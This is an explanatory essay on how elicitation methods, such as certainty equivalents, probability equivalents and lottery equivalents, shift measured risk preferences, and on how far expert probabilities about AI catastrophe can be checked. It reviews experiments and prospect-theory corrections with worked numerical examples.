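# How the elicitation method changes measured risk preferences and expert probabilities about AI

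## What is being measured, and why two methods should agree

Elicitation is a set procedure for getting a person to state a preference or a probability as a number. Decision analysts use it when a choice depends on something no instrument can measure, such as how much risk a patient would accept for a longer life, or how likely an engineer thinks a part is to fail. Economists and psychologists have experimented with it since the 1940s. People who assess AI risks now use it too, because the events that worry them have no history from which to count frequencies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, a panel of 272 experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming business as usual.

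Each measured risk preference or expert probability is the answer to a question, and an analyst can usually ask that question in more than one way. Method dependence is a systematic difference between the answers to two procedures that should, in theory, measure the same thing. It can affect measurements of utility, which is how a person values outcomes when risk is involved, and of subjective probability, which is how likely a person thinks an event is. Analysts often get the probabilities from experts and the utilities from the client (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996, *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*).

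### Two routes to a utility

In this literature, a lottery is any option whose outcome depends on chance with stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. In expected-utility theory, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

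The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms will choose this way. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, a history of the first laboratory attempts to measure utility, describes several of these requirements in plain words. The person can compare any two lotteries, however complicated, and either prefers one or is indifferent. They understand the stated probabilities, even an awkward one like 16.67%, and do not distort them. They get no pleasure from gambling itself, only from what it pays. The agreement between methods depends on all of these requirements.

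Expected-utility theory lets an analyst choose the zero and unit of the utility scale, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zeros and units for temperature. The analyst can therefore set u($0) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, then find the utilities in between. For most people, these do not lie on a straight line. A 50% chance of $1,000 pays $500 on average, and someone who would rather have a sure $400 is risk-averse because they accept a lower average payout to avoid the risk. The theory represents this with a curve that flattens as the sums grow, so each further dollar adds less utility than the one before.

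Two procedures for finding points on the curve dominate the literature. To find a certainty equivalent (CE), the analyst fixes the probability and varies a sure sum until the person finds the sum exactly as good as the lottery. To find a probability equivalent (PE), the analyst fixes the sure sum and varies the chance of the best outcome until the person is again indifferent. Write x for the sure sum, p for the probability in the CE question and q for the probability that the person names in the PE question. Indifference means equal expected utility, so

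CE: u(x) = p · u($1,000) + (1 − p) · u($0) = p

PE: u(x) = q · u($1,000) + (1 − q) · u($0) = q

The left-hand side is the same in both lines, so q must equal p. If the analyst takes the sum from a CE answer and puts it into a PE question, the person should answer with the probability used in the CE question. Wakker and Deneffe state that either method yields the correct utilities if the person maximises expected utility and makes no measurement errors. The same holds for outcomes other than money, such as their example of a scale from immediate death to 80 years in perfect health.

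The simpler method of asking people to rate outcomes from 0 to 100 has no such guarantee. A person could fully obey expected-utility theory and still give ratings that exaggerate some differences between their utilities and shrink others, because the theory doesn't connect ratings to choices between gambles.

In this invented example, the two methods disagree. A person says that $350 for sure is exactly as good as a 50% chance of $1,000, so u($350) = 0.50. The analyst then asks what chance of $1,000 would be exactly as good as a sure $350. The person says 60%, so u($350) = 0.60. Suppose the analyst fits a common one-parameter curve, u(x) = (x/1,000)^r, where r = 1 means indifference to risk and smaller values mean more risk aversion. From the CE answer, 0.35^r = 0.50, so r is about 0.66. From the PE answer, 0.35^r = 0.60, so r is about 0.49. The same person looks a good deal more risk-averse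 in the second measurement, taken minutes later.

The two answers lead to different advice. If the choice is between a 55% chance of $1,000 and a sure $350, the first answer implies that this person should gamble, and the second that they should take the money. The curve fitted to the PE answer also implies that they would accept about $241 for the original 50% lottery, although they said $350. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) found serious inconsistencies between people's two kinds of answer in each of four experiments.

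This person violates what Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), call procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent procedures for assessing preferences produce the same order of preference. They compare it to physical measurement, where everyone assumes that an object has a definite mass and that any sound way of weighing two objects will show the same one to be heavier. A related requirement, description invariance, is that a preference not change when only the wording of the options changes. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, points out that without these two kinds of invariance, no utility function can represent what a person prefers.

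### The same choice of question for beliefs

A subjective probability is a degree of belief in a proposition. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that risk modellers who have no frequencies to work from treat experts' probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them when new information comes in. In *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975) use "probability encoding" to mean eliciting and quantifying a person's judgement about an uncertain quantity. They recommend that a trained interviewer do this in a structured interview.

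An interviewer can ask a technician how long a repair will take in two ways. The first is to fix a value, x, and ask for F(x), the probability that the true value falls below it: "What is the chance that the repair takes less than six hours?" The second is to fix the probability and ask for x: "For what number of hours is there a 25% chance that the repair takes less time?" Statisticians call the answer to the second question the .25 fractile. A technician who answers 25% to the first question must answer six hours to the second, because both answers describe the same point on the same curve. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas et al., 2008) reports an experiment on these two methods. Surveys of AI researchers also use both, asking either for the chance that machines reach some level by a given year or for the year by which that chance reaches a given percentage.

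The two questions about the repair resemble CE and PE only in form, because in each case the analyst fixes one coordinate of a point and asks for the other. The technician is not valuing anything or accepting a gamble, and no utility enters the calculation. Risk aversion therefore cannot explain a disagreement between the two answers, and an explanation that works for gambles needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to forecasts.

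### Checking a stated probability

Nobody can look up a person's true utility for $350, but probabilities allow a kind of outside check, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of statements that turn out true equals the probability the person gave them, at each probability used. In its example, 80% of the statements given a probability of .8 should come true. The person is overconfident if only 70% do and underconfident if 95% do.

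For quantities, the test of calibration uses pairs of fractiles. The true value should fall outside the range between someone's .01 and .99 fractiles 2% of the time. In the experiments Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, it fell outside 20 to 50% of the time. Weather forecasters, who state probabilities daily and soon learn the outcome, did much better.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one false statement that someone rated at .7 doesn't show that they are poorly calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues contrast this with a judge who gives .7 to 10,000 independent statements of which only 25 are true, where something has clearly gone wrong. An event that can happen at most once provides no such set. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If the catastrophe is human extinction and it happens, nobody will be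 alive to score the forecasts. If the century passes without a catastrophe, the first expert had given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.1.

The obvious substitute is to trust people who have done well on other questions, but a good record on moderately hard questions may not carry over to very hard ones. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 general-knowledge items to eight researchers familiar with the literature on overconfidence, as well as to trained and untrained subjects. The untrained group was on average 74% confident and 68% correct. The researchers were 68% confident and 75% correct, apparently because they overcorrected for the error they knew about. In all three groups, calibration changed so much with the difficulty of the items that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff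 doubted one group could be called better calibrated than another without reference to the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the objection much further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is undetectable in practice. The figures depend heavily on that even spread, which places only one event in a hundred in the region where the two forecasters differ. If every event had a one-in-a-million chance, about 300 independent questions would cast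 serious doubt on a forecaster who kept saying 1%, since 300 true 1% risks would all fail to occur only about 5% of the time. The greater difficulty, which they raise separately, is that nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction by AI.

A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because it builds a record of who predicts AI progress well. That is a fair defence of forecasts that resolve within a few years, but the probability of extinction remains about as uncheckable as before. The 2026 workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discusses whether language models could stand in for human experts. It calls calibration against ground truth a key unresolved challenge, and adds that groups of human experts disagree enough to leave even the human baseline uncertain. When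 we can't use outcomes to tell which answer is right, comparing two ways of asking is one of the few tests available. It can expose an inconsistency, but two consistent answers may still both be wrong.

### Noise, bias and what a gap means

One person's answers of 50% and 60% don't show that the method changed the answer, because people can answer the same question differently each time. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone observed in the 1920s that someone who compares the same two lights repeatedly will sometimes call one brighter and sometimes the other. Moscati recounts how Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee allowed for this variation in their utility experiment of 1948–1949 by offering each subject the same gambles many times. If the person in the example would say 54% tomorrow and 47% the day after, the gap between 50% and 60% is random error, and asking more questions will shrink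 it. Bias is a gap that persists in one direction however many times the analyst asks and however many people answer.

In practice the line is harder to draw, because random error can itself push an average in one direction. Suppose someone's r is 0.5 on half of all occasions and 1 on the other half, and they follow expected utility perfectly each time. For a 10% chance of $1,000, they name $10 when r is 0.5 and $100 when r is 1, for an average CE of $55. Asked which chance of $1,000 is worth $55, they say about 23% when r is 0.5 and 5.5% when r is 1, for an average of about 14.5%. The analyst started from 10% and got back 14.5%, although neither question distorted the answers. This happens because the formula is nonlinear in r, so the average of the answers differs from the answer at the average r.

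Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, shows that random variation of this kind can make average certainty equivalents look as if people were systematically misweighting the probabilities. Hershey and Schoemaker considered whether random error could explain their own results, and concluded that it does create bias, but of a different type from the one they had observed. So an experimenter who finds a gap between averages still has to show that random error would not have produced a gap of that size and direction.

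If the gap survives, there are two ways to read it. Slovic introduces them with an old joke about baseball umpires, which he takes from Tversky and Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. On this reading, people have stable values, as they have a body temperature, and report them with some distortion. The person in the example has a single utility for $350, which may be 0.50, 0.60 or neither, and the analyst has to work out how each question distorts the answer and correct for it. Another umpire says of the pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". On this reading, the person had no exact value for $350 until someone asked, and assembled one from whatever the question brought to mind, so averaging the two answers to 0.55 would not recover an underlying value.

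Slovic thinks the evidence favours construction, and Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, extend the claim from preferences to beliefs. *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences* (1995) argues instead that one set of utilities can account for answers that look inconsistent, given the right model of how people handle each task. A gap between two answers is compatible with either view. If a stable value lies underneath, a correction worked out on one set of questions should also predict the answers to another, so testing this would help to separate the two views. Each view may also be right about different topics. Someone who has dealt in modest sums of money all their life could well have a settled attitude to $350 but no settled probability for an event that nobody has ever seen.

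## Experiments comparing certainty equivalents with probability equivalents

Published utility curves differed by elicitation method before anyone set out to compare the methods directly. Fishburn and Kochenberger collected 30 curves from five earlier studies and divided each at a target level of wealth or return. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981) sorted the 28 clearly curved ones by elicitation method in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*. Of the 17 curves from certainty equivalents, 16 implied risk-seeking below the target and 13 implied risk aversion above it. Of the 11 from probability equivalents, 9 implied risk aversion below the target and 8 implied risk-seeking above it.

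The studies also differed in their subjects and in their outcomes, so the method may not have caused the contrast. It was still a good reason not to pool the curves. In the published version of the paper, Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1982), in *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, demonstrated five ways in which an analyst's choices change the measured utility:

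- CE questions generally produce more risk-seeking answers than PE questions.
- The particular probabilities and sums in the lottery matter.
- Lotteries that mix gains with losses give different curves from lotteries that keep them apart.
- People answer differently when they take on a risk than when they pass it to someone else.
- The wording and context of the choice matter.

### Feeding the first answer into the second question

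Hershey and Schoemaker devised a test that compares the two methods within one person. Each subject answered one kind of question and later answered the other kind, built from their first answer. For example, a subject who gave $350 as the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of $1,000 would later be asked what chance of $1,000 is worth as much to them as a sure $350, and should answer 50%.

The test also allows for probability weighting, which means treating stated probabilities as if they were larger or smaller than they are. Write w(p) for the weight a person gives to probability p, and set u($0) = 0. The two answers then imply

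CE: u($350) = w(0.50) · u($1,000)

PE: u($350) = w(q) · u($1,000)

so w(q) = w(0.50). If higher probabilities always get higher weights, q must be 0.50. A gap therefore counts against every theory in which one fixed utility function and one fixed weighting function produce both answers without error.

Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, two with gains and two with losses. In each pair, participants answered the CE question first in one experiment and the PE question first in the other. Using both orders guards against mistaking a change in caution during the session for an effect of the question type. If people became more cautious as a session went on, PE answers would look more cautious when they came second and less cautious when they came first.

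Inconsistencies appeared in all four, and their size depended strongly on whether the outcomes were gains or losses and on the risk attitude the subject had shown in the first answer. According to *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), PE questions gave systematically higher utilities than CE questions, and so made people look more risk-averse.

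The dependence on the first answer is harder to interpret, because chained questions produce some of it automatically. Someone whose usual CE for the 50% lottery is $350 might say $300 on some days and $400 on others. On the power curve that passes through the usual answer, the consistent PE is about 45% for $300 and about 55% for $400. This person will therefore seem to grow bolder in the second question after a cautious first answer, and more cautious after a bold one, even though the method caused neither change. Hershey and Schoemaker ruled out random error as the source of their own pattern and attributed it to subjects treating the sure sum in a PE question as something they stood to lose.

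### Comparing lotteries with lotteries

McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, reported that even when an analyst uses only certainty equivalents (CEs), the utility curve depends on the probability used in the questions. Suppose the analyst wants the sum whose utility is 0.25. The analyst could ask for the CE of a 25% chance of $1,000, or could first ask for the CE of a 50% chance of $1,000, which might be $350, and then for the CE of a 50% chance of $350. Expected-utility theory implies that both methods give the same sum.

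The second route also uses each answer to set the next question. McCord and de Neufville criticised this chaining because it passes on any bias and can magnify it. If a person's CE is a fixed fraction of the prize, as it is with a power utility curve, and each answer is 10% too low for the gamble offered, the final sum in a two-step chain is 19% too low.

McCord and de Neufville traced the dependence on probability to the certainty effect, the extra pull that a sure outcome seems to have on some people. To avoid it, they proposed comparing two lotteries. For example, the analyst might ask what chance, r, of $1,000 would be as good as a 50% chance of $350. Under expected utility 0.50 · u($350) = r · u($1,000), so u($350) = r/0.50, and an answer of 25% gives a utility of 0.50. No question includes a sure outcome, and no question depends on an earlier answer. The experimental support was slight,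 however. *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2010) reports that McCord and de Neufville tested nine subjects with hypothetical money.

Andreoni and Sprenger revived the idea with 76 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and paid each of them for one randomly chosen decision. In a typical task, the student considered a lottery with probability p of $10 and otherwise $30. The uncertainty equivalent is the chance q of $30, with nothing otherwise, that the student finds equally good. With u($0) = 0, expected utility requires

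q = 1 − p · (1 − u($10)/u($30))

Under expected utility, q is a straight line in p whatever the student's attitude to risk, so each extra percentage point on the chance of the smaller prize lowers q by the same amount. A bend in the line is therefore evidence against expected utility, and the experimenter can detect it without assuming a particular utility curve.

The students completed 24 such tasks, covering eight values of p and three pairs of prizes. Up to p = 75%, a straight line fitted the average answers closely. At 95% and above, about 40% of the students violated expected utility. For the $10 and $30 prizes, the average q fell from about 95% at p = 5% to 53.8% at p = 95%, then rose slightly to 54.1% at p = 100%. On average, then, students valued a sure $10 slightly more than a lottery paying $10 with 95% probability and $30 otherwise, even though the lottery always pays at least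 $10. Economists call such a preference a violation of stochastic dominance, and 38% of the students showed one at certainty.

Some of those violations may be slips. Students chose from a list in which the chance of the larger prize mostly rose in steps of five percentage points. For someone neutral to risk, the correct q for these prizes falls by only 3.3 points between p = 95% and p = 100%, so switching one row too late could create a violation. But slips in both directions would cancel out in the average, and the average q also stopped falling near certainty, though only for the $10 and $30 prizes. For $10 and $50, it kept falling in a straight line up to certainty.

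The same students also gave ordinary certainty equivalents, which followed a familiar pattern, as if people gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Andreoni and Sprenger found that this pattern came from the students who had violated dominance. They suggest that, because every CE question offers a sure sum as one option, a special preference for certainty could be mistaken for probability weighting.

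Later evidence casts doubt on whether this preference for certainty is general. Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, used lotteries from the full range of probabilities. They found that the opposite violation, in which people were less drawn to an option when it was certain, was much more common than the certainty effect. Andreoni and Sprenger's results near certainty may therefore depend on their particular lotteries or on their lists.

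### Five methods with the same students

Bleichrodt and colleagues compared certainty equivalents, probability equivalents and three other methods in one experiment on health. They recruited 65 economics students at the University of Murcia and paid them €36 each to attend five sessions, at least a week apart, with a different method in each. The students took home a practice question before every session and had to explain their answer before starting.

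The students answered questions about 13, 24 and 38 years of life in each of two health states. In state A, a person has some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain, and moderate anxiety or depression, but can carry on with work and leisure. State B is the same except that the person cannot carry on with these activities. The scale runs from 0 for death to 1 for full health.

In the first session, which used probability equivalence, students compared 13 certain years in state A with a gamble between 13 years in full health and death. They named the chance of full health that made the two options equally good. The median answer was 0.58, which is also the utility of state A by this method. In the second session, each student saw the gamble again with their own probability and named the number of certain years in state A that was as good as the gamble. A consistent student would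 say 13, but the median answer was 17.

If the value of life-years is linear, so that 26 years are worth twice as much as 13, the CE utility of state A is 0.58 × 13/17, or about 0.44. A curved value for life-years would change that figure, but the two answers would still conflict, because anyone who prefers more life to less must value 17 years in state A more than 13.

In value equivalence (VE), the probability and the sure outcome are fixed, and respondents give the length of the good outcome. The other two methods follow McCord and de Neufville in comparing two lotteries. Respondents give a probability in probability lottery equivalence (PLE) and a number of years in value lottery equivalence (VLE). The table shows the questions for state A and the utilities calculated from the median answers, again assuming that utility is linear in life-years.

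| Method | Question about 13 years in state A | Median answer | Utility, 13 years | Utility, 24 years | Utility, 38 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VE | 13 years in A for sure equals the student's PE probability of how many healthy years? | 17 years | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| PE | 13 years in A for sure equals what chance of 13 healthy years? | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| CE | The student's PE gamble equals how many years in A for sure? | 17 years | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
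| PLE | A 35% chance of 13 years in A equals what chance of 13 healthy years? | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| VLE | A 35% chance of 13 years in A equals a 35% chance of how many healthy years? | 6 years | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

These utilities only illustrate the individual data. Multiplying medians doesn't give the median utility, because the student with the median PE answer may not be the one with the median CE answer. Using each student's own answers, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that the typical order was VE > PE > CE > PLE > VLE. In the 13-year column, CE is instead slightly below the two lottery methods.

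Under the assumption that the value of life-years is linear, the difference between PLE and VLE was not statistically significant, while almost all the other differences were. The apparent support this gives McCord and de Neufville's remedy depends on that assumption. When Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted a power curve to the value of life-years, every difference between PLE and VLE became significant. A comparison that doesn't require a curve is more favourable to the remedy. Students' PE answers for state A rose from 0.58 to 0.72 as duration increased, although the multiplicative model that Bleichrodt and colleagues used implies that they should stay the same. The students' PLE answers barely changed.

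The CE and VE questions both used the student's PE answer, so an error in the first session carried over into the second and fourth. If students had named probabilities that were too high, the CE gamble would have been too attractive, and they would have asked for more than 13 years in state A to match it, as they did. But the VE gamble would also have been too attractive, so a prize of fewer than 13 healthy years should have been enough. For state A, students asked for significantly more at all three durations, so overstated probabilities alone cannot explain both results.

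Every student answered the PE questions before the CE questions, which raises a similar worry. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that answers did not become less scattered or closer to expected utility in later sessions, which is evidence against a practice effect. A lower opinion of state A after the first session would not explain both the CE and VE answers. It would have led students to ask for more years in state A in the CE question, as they did, but to accept fewer healthy years in the VE session, where they asked for more. The order could still have affected the size of the gaps.

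Experiments about death and years of illness have to use hypothetical outcomes. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite a review of experiments with moderate sums of money, in which real payment made answers to such tasks less variable but did not systematically change their pattern. This is somewhat reassuring, though imagining in your twenties that you will die in 13 years is very different from playing for a few dollars. The researchers also excluded 19 of the 65 students from the analysis of state B, and two from that of state A, because their choices implied that they did not always want to live longer. These students gave the states the lowest utilities.

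These limitations don't undermine the finding that the methods can disagree among people who understood the questions, because the theory also applies to students and imaginary outcomes. But the size of the disagreement may not be the same in patients, so nobody should use the difference between 0.58 and 0.44 as a correction for them.

### Separate groups and real lotteries

Giving each person only one kind of question rules out chaining and order effects more directly. In *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, Sprenger (2010) randomly assigned 136 undergraduates to give either certainty equivalents or probability equivalents, in both cases through series of choices. He kept the wording neutral so that nobody would feel they already owned the lottery or the money.

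The CE group was close to risk neutral. Students in the PE group were three to four times as likely to show risk aversion, and the difference remained when Sprenger controlled for numeracy, cognitive ability, demographics and self-reported risk attitudes. He found the same contrast within individuals in data from Andreoni and Sprenger's 76 students. Because the main comparison was randomized and no answer determined a later question, it is the clearest evidence that the type of question itself changes measured risk aversion. Like most of the research, it involved undergraduates and fairly small sums.

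The CE group may have appeared nearly risk neutral partly because the choices were presented in lists. In an experiment with online workers, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that people chose a lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list than when they faced it alone. If both kinds of list have this effect equally, Sprenger's comparison between the groups still holds, but the absolute level of risk aversion measured in each group does not.

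Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, estimated risk attitudes from certainty equivalents and from probability equivalents, and found no correlation between the two sets of estimates. Noisy answers pull any correlation towards zero, so this doesn't prove that the methods measure unrelated things. But a person who looks unusually cautious by one method may look ordinary by the other, so an analyst can't reconcile the methods by subtracting a constant or by treating probability equivalents as a stricter scale.

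### Gaps that change direction

In several of these experiments, probability equivalents produced more risk aversion than certainty equivalents, but the direction can depend on the probabilities and sums involved. With certainty equivalents, people typically look risk-seeking when the chance of a gain is small and risk-averse when it is large. The opposite holds for losses, and researchers call the combined result the fourfold pattern. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, cite Feldman and Ferraro (2024) for evidence that probability equivalents reverse the fourfold pattern, and they found the same reversal in their own new experiments. When they estimated risk preferences from probability equivalents, people appeared to underweight small probabilities and overweight large ones.

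Similar errors in the numbers people state can produce both patterns, even though the patterns look contradictory. Suppose someone overstates small answers in both tasks. When asked what sure sum matches a 5% chance of $1,000, they might say $80, which looks risk-seeking because the lottery pays $50 on average. When asked what chance of $1,000 matches a sure $50, they might say 8%, which looks risk-averse because a 5% chance would pay $50 on average. Understating large answers has the opposite effect in each task.

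Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, then showed that this kind of disagreement can arise without a sure outcome. They asked 252 online participants to value four pairs of lotteries. The two lotteries in each pair paid the same on average, but one was riskier. In the first pair, the riskier lottery was a 2% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $3. In the last pair, the riskier lottery was an 18% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $27.

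Participants valued the lotteries in four formats. In two of them they named a sum of money, which they would receive with a 20% chance in one format and a 50% chance in the other. In the remaining two they named a chance of winning, with a prize of $30 in one and $40 in the other. Anyone who puts a higher value on one lottery in a pair should do so in every format. Instead, the typical preference was different each time:

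| Participants valued the lottery against | Pairs where the riskier lottery has a 2% or 4% chance | Pairs where the riskier lottery has a 16% or 18% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A sum of money with a 20% chance | Riskier preferred | Safer preferred |
| A chance of $30 | Safer preferred | Riskier preferred |
| A sum of money with a 50% chance | Riskier preferred | Riskier preferred |
| A chance of $40 | Safer preferred | Safer preferred |

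Differences between people do not easily explain these reversals. Wherever the average preference changed between two formats, at least half of the participants contradicted themselves, mostly in the same direction as the averages. The stakes were low, with a one-in-five chance that any of a participant's decisions would count and an average bonus of $0.87, so some people may have answered carelessly. But careless errors that were equally likely to raise or lower an answer would not produce four different orderings. Shubatt and Yang argue that people's answers shift towards the range of values they find hard to compare with the lottery.

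The result weakens the case for lottery-against-lottery questions as a general remedy, because every option in the 2026 experiment was risky and the format still determined which lottery people appeared to prefer. The result also limits what an analyst can infer from knowing only that a study used probability equivalents. Naming a chance of winning $30 made people look risk-averse when the lotteries had low values and risk-seeking when they had high ones, while naming a chance of winning $40 made them look risk-averse throughout.

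## Models that explain why the two methods disagree

In the health experiment, and in Sprenger's comparison of two separate groups, people looked more cautious when they named a probability than when they named a sure outcome. In Shubatt and Yang's work, the direction of this gap depended on the size of the sum. Researchers have offered five main explanations: random error, a shift of reference point, probability weighting, scale compatibility, and the difficulty of comparing unlike options. These explanations imply different directions for the gap and different points on the scale where it should be largest, so experiments can partly separate them.

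### Random error

In a chained test, an error in the first answer carries into the second question and makes people seem to move back towards their usual attitude to risk. If such errors were the whole explanation, this shift would appear whichever method came first, and neither method would make people look more cautious overall. If PE questions themselves make people cautious, the second answer should look more cautious when PE comes second and less cautious when CE comes second.

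Hershey and Schoemaker examined error in the stated answers and error in the utility function, and found that neither could produce the pattern in their data. Error carried from one answer into the next question also cannot explain the gap between Sprenger's two groups, because their questions were not chained.

Noise can still distort averages without a chain. In an example from Wilcox, a person has the utility curve u(x) = x^r, where r is 0.5 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Their average certainty equivalent is about 7.6% of the prize for a 5% chance of winning it and about 92.7% for a 95% chance, as if they overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones. Wilcox also proves that, for one family of distributions of r, the averages exactly match a widely used probability-weighting function.

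### A sure sum that becomes the reference point

Hershey and Schoemaker's preferred explanation depends on what stays fixed while the person searches for an answer. In a PE question, the sure $350 never changes, so the person may treat it as already theirs. The gamble, described as $1,000 or nothing, then looks like a chance to gain another $650 and a risk of losing $350. In a CE question, the gamble stays fixed and the sure sum changes, so the person has no reason to use the sure sum as a reference point. They may instead judge both options against the gamble's worst outcome, so that nothing counts as a loss.

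Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Let λ be the number of times more heavily a loss counts, let u be the utility of $350 on a scale from 0 to 1, and leave probability weighting aside for the moment. A person who starts from $350 is indifferent when the expected gain balances the weighted expected loss:

q · (1 − u) = λ · (1 − q) · u

Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = λ · u/(1 − u)

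The odds the person states are λ times the odds expected utility requires. The invented person gave $350 as the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of $1,000, and then asked for a 60% chance in the PE question. Those answers fit this equation with u = 0.50 and λ = 1.5. With λ = 2.25, a common estimate, the same person would have asked for 69%.

One pair of answers can't test the idea, because some value of λ will fit any gap in this direction. But the equation also predicts that whenever λ is above 1, the PE answer should be too high for every sum between the two prizes, and that the shift should be largest around the middle of the scale. The same reasoning applies to losses. If a sure loss of $350 becomes the reference point, a gamble between losing nothing and losing $1,000 becomes a mixture of a gain and a further loss, which makes it less attractive. Hershey and Schoemaker concluded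 that this one change of reference point explained their results completely and simply.

The five-method health experiment was a harder test of the reference shift. In value equivalence (VE), as in PE, the sure outcome stays fixed, so it should be the reference point in both. A respondent whose PE answer made 13 years in state A as good as a 58% chance of 13 healthy years should therefore answer 13 healthy years when the VE question uses that same 58% chance. The median answer was 17 years. The reference shift correctly predicted that CE answers would exceed 13 years, but it does not explain why VE answers did too.

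### Probability weighting

The idea of a reference point comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992 as a description of how people actually choose under risk. Prospect theory also replaces each stated probability with a decision weight. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

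When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 10% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.19, and a 90% chance gets about 0.71. Probabilities below a point between 30% and 40% are overweighted, and those above it are underweighted.

Probability weighting alone cannot produce a gap in Hershey and Schoemaker's chained test, because the test allows for it. But weighting does explain why utilities measured from certainty equivalents depend on the probability in the question. In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) measured each person's utility for money with lotteries that gave a one-third chance of the better outcome, and again with lotteries that gave a two-thirds chance. With Tversky and Kahneman's γ, one-third receives a weight of about 0.34, so assuming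 expected utility should distort the first measurement little, but two-thirds receives a weight of only about 0.51. The two sets of utilities differed significantly when Abdellaoui and colleagues assumed expected utility, and the difference disappeared when they allowed for weighting.

However, Andreoni and Sprenger found strong evidence against prospect theory's probability weighting and in favour of a direct preference for certainty. That preference might explain differences between questions that include a sure outcome and questions that compare two lotteries. It can't easily explain the gap between CE and PE, because both questions compare a sure outcome with a gamble.

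### Correcting the answers with prospect theory

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, combined loss aversion and probability weighting into a correction for measured utilities. Their formulas follow from a short derivation in which the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has utility 1, and the sure outcome has utility u. The weights that people give to probabilities are w+ for gains and w− for losses.

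In a PE question the sure outcome is the reference point. The gamble is worth u, plus the weighted gain, minus the weighted loss, so indifference means

u = u + w+(p) · (1 − u) − λ · w−(1 − p) · u

Cancelling the u on each side and solving gives

PE utility = w+(p) / (w+(p) + λ · w−(1 − p))

In a CE question with the worst outcome as the reference point, everything is a gain. The loss term drops out, leaving

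CE utility = w+(p)

If λ = 1 and the weights equal the probabilities, both formulas reduce to p, the answer under expected utility.

If the value of life-years is linear, the correction nearly closes the gap between the PE and CE utilities in the median answers about 13 years in state A. Before correction, the two utilities were 0.58 and 0.44. For the PE answer of 0.58, Tversky and Kahneman's parameters give w+(0.58) = 0.463 and w−(0.42) = 0.404, with λ = 2.25. The corrected PE utility is therefore 0.463 / (0.463 + 2.25 × 0.404), or about 0.34. In the CE question, respondents matched the same gamble with 17 years in state A, so the corrected utility of 13 years is 0.463 × 13/17, or about 0.35.

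Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker reported that the same correction removed the discrepancies between PE and CE in their experiment. In the later experiment with five methods, it did not remove them all. For 24 years in state A, the corrected medians are about 0.40 from PE and 0.46 from CE, and for 38 years about 0.44 and 0.50. The correction reversed the sign of the gap, as if it had lowered the PE answers too much. Bleichrodt and colleagues found the remaining difference significant at both durations in state A, and at 38 years in the worse state B.

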